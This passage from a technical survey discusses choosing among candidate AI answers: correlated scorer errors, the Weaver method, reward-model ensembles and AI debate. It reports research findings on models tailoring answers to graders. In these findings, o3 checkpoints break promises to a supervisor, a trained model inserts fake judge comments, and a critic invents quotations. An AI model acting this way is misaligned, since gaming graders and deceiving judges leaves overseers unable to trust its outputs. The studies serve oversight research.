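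A model might also tailor its answers to the grader more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to help behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

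They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's beliefs about the grader came to matter much more during training.

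These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and the experiment did not involve choosing among candidates. But if a model writes answers to score well with the grader, this tendency is likely to affect all of its candidates, and drawing more won't remove it. A false-positive rate measured on another model's honest mistakes would then be too low.

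## Do several weak scorers add up to a strong one?

One scorer may accept a convincing wrong answer that another might catch. If scorers make their errors independently, combining a few mediocre ones can give a reliable verdict. When each scorer is right on 70% of answers, for example, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as scorers are added, as long as their errors are independent and each is better than chance.

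Bayes' theorem shows how to combine several scorers' verdicts on one candidate. In the earlier example, the scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 5% of the candidates are correct. With three copies of that scorer, the first acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR/FPR, or 9, which raises the probability from 5% to 32%. A second acceptance raises it to 81%, and a third to 97%. A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), or 1/9, so if two scorers accept and one rejects, the probability is again 32%.

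We can multiply like this only if the scorers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all three scorers accept the same 5% of wrong answers, and that their other errors are independent. Each still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, so testing any one scorer would give the same result as before. But only 43% of the candidates that all three accept are now correct. Out of 64 candidates, all three accept about 3 wrong ones and 2.3 correct ones. Adding more scorers cannot remove those 3. Even if a panel accepted every correct answer and made no other mistakes, only 51% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

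### How many independent votes a panel is worth

To measure how much two judges' errors overlap, we can mark each item 1 if a judge gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent errors. The panel is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

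independent judges, the same formula that Bay and Yearick use for repeated attempts at one problem.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Bay and Yearick cite, measured this for nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

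The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected of independent judges. Using judges from different companies helped little. The two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

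Some of this overlap comes from the task. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, and on an ambiguous pair all nine judges may reasonably choose the less popular label. Kohli estimates that even ten people would be worth only about 5.8 independent votes. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the judges were worth just 2.7 independent votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

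*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The strong judges were three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
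| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All strong judges | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Strong judges and small models | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok made few errors, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correlation between a strong judge's errors and a small model's was only about 0.07, so adding the small models doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed panel was more accurate than the six strong judges, but this may be partly because ties, which cannot occur with eleven judges, counted as errors. On a set of safety questions, where the strong judges had a smaller lead over the small models, the mixed panel did best.

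Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict a vote's accuracy. It describes how precisely a panel measures an average, not how good the judges are.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A simple majority vote gives a poor scorer as much influence as a good one. With enough graded answers, we could measure each scorer's error rates and use Bayes' theorem to combine their votes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, estimates these rates mostly from how often the scorers agree, rather than from graded answers. It has four steps.

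Model judges already answer yes or no, but reward models give numbers on different scales. To turn these into verdicts, Weaver rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then uses a small graded sample to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a yes.

**Dropping poor scorers.** A scorer that accepts nearly every answer or almost none usually carries little information. If between 20% and 80% of the candidates are correct, Weaver drops scorers that accept a share outside that range. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops scorers that accept more than 80%, and if more than 80% are correct, it drops those that accept less than 20%.

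**Estimating the error rates.** Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, which comes from the graded sample. Scorer i accepts some correct candidates and some wrong ones, so the share it accepts is

aᵢ = p·TPRᵢ + (1 − p)·FPRᵢ.

If two scorers' errors are independent, the share that both accept is

aᵢⱼ = p·TPRᵢ·TPRⱼ + (1 − p)·FPRᵢ·FPRⱼ.

We can find the left-hand sides by counting, without knowing which candidates are correct. With 33 scorers, there are 528 pairs but only 66 unknown rates. Weaver searches for the rates that best fit all the equations.

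To see why agreement reveals accuracy, write dᵢ for TPRᵢ − FPRᵢ, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. The two equations then give

aᵢⱼ − aᵢ·aⱼ = p(1 − p)·dᵢ·dⱼ.

The left-hand side is how much more often two scorers both accept a candidate than they would by chance. Call it cᵢⱼ. Three scorers give three such equations, and solving them for the first scorer gives

d₁² = c₁₂·c₁₃ / (c₂₃·p(1 − p)).

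For example, if p = 0.5 and the excess agreements are c₁₂ = 0.12, c₁₃ = 0.04 and c₂₃ = 0.03, then d₁ = 0.8, and the same method gives d₂ = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.2. Because the equation contains a square, it gives the same result for a good scorer as for one that is wrong as reliably as the good one is right. Weaver therefore has to assume that most of its scorers are better than chance.

**Combining the verdicts.** For each candidate, Weaver calculates

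P(correct | verdicts) = p·∏P(verdictᵢ | correct) / [p·∏P(verdictᵢ | correct) + (1 − p)·∏P(verdictᵢ | wrong)],

where ∏ means multiplying over all the scorers. This is the calculation from the three-scorer example, with each scorer's own error rates. Weaver returns the candidate with the highest probability.

Shared errors distort the estimates in the third step. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), which applies Weaver to another task, explains that scorers tend to get more weight when their votes agree with the others'. But scorers also agree when they make the same mistakes. If shared mistakes raise c₁₂ from 0.12 to 0.16 in the example above, the estimates for the first two scorers rise to 0.92 and 0.69 and the estimate for the third falls to 0.17, even though no scorer's accuracy has changed.

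### What Weaver gained

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write 100 candidate answers for each question in four sets: competition mathematics, difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), and two collections of exam questions. The 33 scorers were open reward models and model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

| Selection rule | Average of four sets | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
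| First candidate | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote among the candidates | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Coverage | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between the accuracy of a single candidate and coverage. When models of at most about 8 billion parameters were used to generate and score the candidates, Weaver reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote. Coverage was 97.4%, so a large selection gap remained.

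Weaver's weights explain only part of its advantage over plain averaging. The ten averaged reward models were the leaders on a public ranking, which was a poor guide to performance on these questions. Elsewhere in the paper, a different plain average reaches 85.3% over the same four sets, compared with 87.9% for Weaver. The choice of scorers may therefore matter more than their weights. In another test, skipping Weaver's second step, which drops poor scorers, lowered its average accuracy from 85.2% to 79.4%.

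The choice of scorers also helps explain why weighting did so little for Kohli's panel. Kohli tried a similar method that estimates error rates from agreement, and accuracy on the sentence pairs fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. Across four datasets, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. Kohli's judges all had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so weights had little to correct, whereas the accuracies of Saad-Falcon and colleagues' scorers differed by about 30 percentage points.

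Adding different scorers also helped more than repeating the same one. On GPQA, the best reward model was right 58.4% of the time with one score per candidate and 55.3% with five, each from a different prompt. Combining the five best reward models, which had to be identified using the answer key, gave 64.1%. *FUSE* (2026), which describes a way to combine scorers without labels, gives the familiar reason that repetition averages out only random errors.

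Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the scores from their larger scorers had an average correlation of 0.03, and present this as a sign of diversity. The low correlation is weak evidence that the scorers make independent errors. Good scorers should agree fairly often because they all respond to correctness, so a correlation near zero could also mean that many of the scores contained little information.

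Weaver's graded sample was only 5 to 10 questions per set, which is small compared with ordinary training. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached only 55.9% on GPQA when trained on 1% of the labels. But for a multiple-choice question, one entry in an answer key is enough to grade all 100 candidates. With essays or research plans, someone would have to read the candidates one by one, so even 5 to 10 questions could require hundreds of judgements.

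Running 33 scorers on every candidate also takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities from the question and the candidate. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that it uses 99.97% less computation, though the operation counts they list for GPQA imply about 97% less. They trained it on 80% of the questions in a set and tested it on the rest. When they trained it on only 5%, its accuracy on GPQA was 42.6%, no better than taking the first candidate. The small model therefore saves computation on more questions of the same kind, but a new kind of question would need all 33 scorers again.

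### When candidates are optimised against the panel

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues had earlier tried to prevent overoptimization by combining reward models. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they measured true quality with a large gold model. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped at random, best-of-n with the average eventually overoptimized. They saw no decline with the other two rules for up to 12,500 candidates.

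*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was less optimistic. It compared reward models that differed only in the last stage of training with models that were also pretrained separately on different samples of text. When best-of-n was used to select summaries, a larger reward model rated the selected summary higher than an unselected one 85.3% of the time with a single scorer, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately.

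However, a model they trained against such a panel learned to exploit errors that the members shared. About half of its answers to everyday requests became lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Its summaries doubled in length. The reward models had learned from the same human preferences, which slightly favoured longer summaries, so they all overrated length. Random label errors like those in Coste and colleagues' experiment probably cancel out more easily.

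Zhou tested a panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model on the wrong answers from self-play. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models did. After the self-play training, the models accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47%. All three actually accepted 55%, and 65% on average over three training runs. The correlation between their errors made the panel worse, but independent judges with the same error rates would also have failed, because each model accepted most of the wrong answers. The panel accepted about 64% of correct answers, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.2 (0.64/0.55).

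Zhou also proves a limit on combining judges. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Then the same is true of any rule for combining their verdicts that accepts an answer when all the judges do, and under which an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection. If every judge is certain to accept a wrong answer, so is the rule. If three judges each accept one kind of error 99% of the time, requiring all three to agree still lets through at least 97% of those errors. These results apply to majority votes and to weighted votes with positive weights. They also apply to Weaver when it accepts answers that score above a threshold, provided each scorer it keeps has a higher estimated true-positive rate than false-positive rate.

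The proof does not show how common such errors are. They were much rarer in Zhou's programming test, where the model had not been trained on any judge's approval. Individually, the three judges accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of wrong programs. They unanimously accepted 16%, which is more than twice what independent errors would give but lower than the strictest judge's 26%.

This difference is the main reason Zhou's results are compatible with Weaver's. Llama wrote its 100 candidates without feedback from Weaver's scorers, so an error that all the scorers accepted could appear only by chance. In self-play, training made errors more common when a judge accepted them, and the other judges accepted many of the same errors. When Zhou used the three-judge panel to reward the model, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a judge not used in training, the share rose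 from 56% to 85%, while the model's accuracy did not change.

The experiments differ in other ways too. Llama was right 68% of the time on its first attempt, and Qwen only about 20%. Weaver had far more scorers, some of them trained specifically to judge mathematics. Selecting from a fixed set of candidates is also a mild form of optimisation against the panel. Saad-Falcon and colleagues still saw gains with up to 1,024 candidates, but drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one will contain a rare error that every scorer overrates.

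Someone can grade a sample of the candidates that every scorer accepts to find out how common such errors are. If many are wrong, reweighting the scorers won't help, because every scorer accepted all of these candidates. The panel then needs a scorer that uses different evidence, such as one that runs the program or reads the source document.

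## Can argument between models expose a wrong answer?

In a debate, one model looks for flaws in an answer and points them out, so the judge only has to decide whether the objections hold, rather than find the flaws itself.

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the first, in which two models argue and a separate judge decides which one is right. The second has no judge and is closer to a discussion. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and arguments, revise their own answers and then vote.

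A judged debate can select an answer in two ways. Two models can each defend a different candidate, and the judge picks the winner. This is a pairwise comparison with arguments added, so it fits into a knockout or any other pairwise format. Alternatively, a critic can attack a single candidate, which the judge then accepts or rejects. The critic and judge together act as a scorer with a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate. In a discussion, the models instead revise their answers before an ordinary vote. They may settle on an answer that none of them gave at first, so the result can be correct even if none of the original candidates was.

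### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know every argument for and against each place, because if both sides argue as well as possible, each directs the debate to the other's weakest point. The single line of argument they follow is then evidence about all the lines they don't.

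A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. The judge can't count them all, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to one that is. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

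Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and enough rounds, debate lets a fast judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees only an answer and supporting evidence can settle the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues hoped that training models to win debates would bring them closer to perfect play, and that the trained models could then answer questions without debating. People who use debate to choose among candidate answers typically use models not trained to debate, so the theory offers no guarantee in their case.

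"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and recognised 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The players could see the whole image, so they could give the judge evidence it lacked. That evidence was reliable because they couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a model arguing about a research plan can make things up.

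### Flaws hidden in a long argument

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. With limited computing power, he may know only that there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he picks a range at random, Alice can divide it again.

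An error can be so well hidden in a long argument that a critic finds no specific flaw. Barnes and Christiano, who ran many debates between people, call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A judge who accepts answers when the critic finds no specific flaw will let these errors through, but rejecting them would also throw out correct answers that have long arguments.

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for a model to produce, even if the model's reasoning is short.

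Prover-estimator debate, the newer proposal, gives Bob an easier task. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to state how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim in the same way until they reach one that a person can judge directly. At that point,

Alice's reward = direction · (verdict − Bob's probability),

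where the direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Earlier rounds have similar but smaller rewards, which depend on whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the one he gave for the claim above them.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. That averages to zero, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both players.

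Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold down Alice's average reward for false answers without using much more computation than she does. This works only if she divides each claim into a few subclaims, because their bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each additional one. An honest Alice can also win, provided that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ·ε, for some modest number ρ. (The original definition of stability contained an error, which a version from July 2026 corrects.)

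For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies find this would be overturned only if a quarter of the favourable ones were wrong, so ρ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to 10%. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of separate evidence better than it suits long chains of reasoning. If Alice can defend a correct answer only with an unstable argument, she may lose.

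The guarantees also concern average rewards over many debates. A correct answer is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the players divide a claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256, while the last round alone can add or subtract almost 1. Training can average over enough debates to detect such a small difference, but a single debate would be weak evidence of whether a particular candidate is correct.

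### A critic when nothing is hidden

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate did better when judges had to answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic problems, which the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the text, so part of the advantage seems to come from the debaters quoting evidence. Showing the judge the document, as Kumar and colleagues did, can give some of the same benefit.

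Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks where no information was hidden. A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and another copy of that model acted as a critic, which could agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

They measured the judge's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions it accepts as correct. They calculated the same score for "wrong" verdicts and averaged the two, so a judge couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

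| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points.

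The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones in the three pairings that gained, and about as good in the other two. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough to produce a gain.

The judges also differed in how they treated the critic. Elasky and colleagues examined the judges' written reasoning in cases where the verdict was right. The judges that benefited from debate almost always checked the solution themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked it in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% in debates, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is a better judge than the judge itself and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims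 to check. The same two pairings failed to meet both of these requirements, so the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would be enough.

When debate helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct solutions as before. How much this helps selection depends on the share of candidates that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, and a critic lowers the judge's false-positive rate from 30% to 20%. If half the candidates are correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct rises from 75% to 82%. If only 5% are correct, it rises from 14% to 19%.

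Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairings that improved and had no measurable effect on the scores. Adding a second consultant didn't match debate's results on the programming problems, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. For selection, this suggests asking for one critique of each candidate and using the remaining computation elsewhere.

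The judge may even be unnecessary. In the pairings that gained, judges that saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, so accepting those verdicts would have worked about as well. A separate judge is more useful if the critic might mislead, but Elasky and colleagues did not test a critic whose goal was to win.

### A panel that debates each candidate

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from a more elaborate procedure. They collected 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition problems, with one correct answer and two or three wrong ones per problem. Five copies of GPT-5.2 examined every candidate. One solved the problem independently, one tested boundary cases, and the others checked the algebra, the use of theorems and the numbers. The copies then debated for up to five rounds, and each had to perform a new check in every round.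 The system accepted a candidate only if at least three copies found evidence that it was correct.

| Average of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct candidates rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Accepted candidates that were correct | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every candidate classified correctly, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

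The single judge was a weak baseline, since it was right about 73% of the time and rejecting every candidate would have been right 70% of the time. But the debate system's error rates are good even without that comparison. Its false-positive rate was about 2%, compared with 18% for the single judge, so its approval multiplied the odds that a candidate was correct by about 29, while the single judge's approval multiplied them by about 3. If only 5% of candidates were correct and the error rates stayed the same, about 60% of the candidates accepted by the debate system would be correct, compared with 13% of those accepted by the single judge.

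The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the debate. The system made up to 25 calls per candidate, while the single judge made one. Cheng and colleagues did not test five specialised judges that vote without communicating. The copy that solved the problem independently may have caught many errors by itself, much as commit-first judging does. At 25 calls each, 64 candidates would need up to 1,600 calls.

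### Training the writer and the critic together

A critic might also keep a model from learning to write convincing errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. The training used only verdicts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged each solution eight times. The writer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

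Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training with the answer key. The critic's 2-point gain is small, but the stability is useful because without an answer key no one can tell when to stop training.

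The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack them, because only attacks earned a reward. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the writer reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised the model's accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore help mainly when the critic has an incentive to deceive, which would explain why they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

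Some of the failed variants are also relevant to choosing among answers. In preliminary runs, a critic that was not trained alongside the writer was no better than no critic. A critic that works well on one model's answers may therefore stop working after developers train that model against it. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, without a critic, led the model to exploit the judge even faster than showing it one. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that used best-of-n to make the debaters more persuasive. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

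### People and models as judges

People seem to judge more accurately after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, and another copy argued for a false one. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the share of judges who chose the true statement from 41% to 58%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

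Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a smaller gain of the same kind for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. So a person choosing between two conflicting answers does better when a model defends each one than when one model explains its answer.

Carro and colleagues also found that human judges were right more often when they were confident after a debate. In two of the experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A selection rule could accept only the confident choices and send the others for further checks.

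The results for model judges were mixed. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, from 85% to 90% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that could be chance. Even after this decline, Claude was far more accurate than people were after their improvement. A judge that is usually right from the start has little to gain from a debate and can be talked out of a correct answer.

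To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give the models true or false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but the other three models hardly changed. These three may have kept their false beliefs because the prompt told them to. Rahman and colleagues found that model judges were about as accurate as people after a debate, and more accurate (78.5%) when the prompt gave each model a human-like persona.

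### When the models talk before they vote

Discussion can make a group of models more certain without making it more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether Python programs were correct, first independently and then in three rounds of discussion. In each round, every model saw the other six verdicts and a short extract from the reasoning behind each.

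In one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, but the vote was split on 16 of them, which gave some warning of an error. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and the vote was unanimous on all of them. When a model changed its verdict in the first round, it moved towards the majority 96% of the time.

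Shu repeated the first round with parts of the discussion removed, and compared the results on 280 programs:

| What each model saw before its second verdict | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| No second verdict | 43% |
| Only a request to look again | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

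Most of the agreement therefore appeared even when the models saw nothing from each other, and the arguments added only about 4 points. These figures describe fairly easy programs. Shu started with 600 programs but dropped any for which a model's verdict was unreadable, which happened far more often when the models disagreed. Most of the unreadable verdicts came from one model, and the pattern was the same without that model.

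The disagreement lost in the discussion would have helped decide what to check. On all 600 programs, the independent majority was right 65% of the time when the vote was 4 to 3, and 86% of the time otherwise. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before the discussion, this corrected the verdict on two of the 291 programs that remained in every round. Afterwards it corrected none, because one vote can't change a large majority. A selection rule should therefore record independent votes first and use the splits to decide which candidates deserve a check that takes more work.

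Whether discussion favours correct answers may depend on how similar the models are. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Requiring a consensus lowered the group's accuracy from 49% to 44%. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority were more likely to switch to the right answer than away from it, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

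*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared what models wrote in a discussion with the options they chose on 50 political and social opinion questions, which have no right answer. When the prompt called for a friendly tone, models reported strong agreement with each other in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group. When it called for a hostile tone, they did so in 10% to 19%. Yet in every group, more than 90% of final choices matched the initial ones. How strongly models say they agree is therefore a poor signal for choosing among answers, because it depends heavily on the tone the prompt asks for.

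Shu's models also changed few of their verdicts, only 12% in the first round of discussion. With seven models, though, that is nearly one change per program, enough to remove most of the disagreement. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), whom Shu cites, found that voting accounts for most of the gains researchers had attributed to discussion. A plain vote among the original answers would therefore often do nearly as well with less computation.

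## How many candidates should be drawn, and how greedily should one choose?

Selecting answers by score involves deciding how many candidates to draw and how strongly to favour the highest score. In best-of-n, drawing more candidates also makes the choice greedier. Other rules let the two be set separately, so extra candidates can help without giving the scorer's rarest mistakes more influence.

### The best n for an imperfect scorer

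Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering, which I will call the target. Suppose scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1. Two quantities matter. The first is ε², the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers. The second, C, measures how different the target is from the model. To calculate it, divide each answer's probability under the target by its probability under the model, and average this ratio over the target's answers. A target that picks at random from the best quarter of the model's answers has C = 4. (The paper calls C the coverage coefficient, but it isn't the same as coverage in the sense of pass@n.)

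Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in average quality is at most

C/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the model. If the scorer's errors are concentrated on the answers whose probability increases most, the average error among returned answers can reach about ε√n. For example, with ε = 0.02, the scorer could overrate one candidate in 100 by 0.2 and make no other errors. A sample of 100 would then contain at least one overrated candidate 63% of the time, and that candidate would win if the others were close in quality.

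The sum is smallest at

n = (2C/ε)^(2/3).

With C = 4 and ε = 0.02, the limit on the shortfall is lowest at about 54 candidates, where it is 0.22. It rises to 0.46 at 500 candidates and to 1 at 2,500, where it guarantees nothing. A scorer with a tenth of the error would justify about 4.6 times as many candidates. These figures show only the general shape of the trade-off, because the formula omits constants and describes the worst case.

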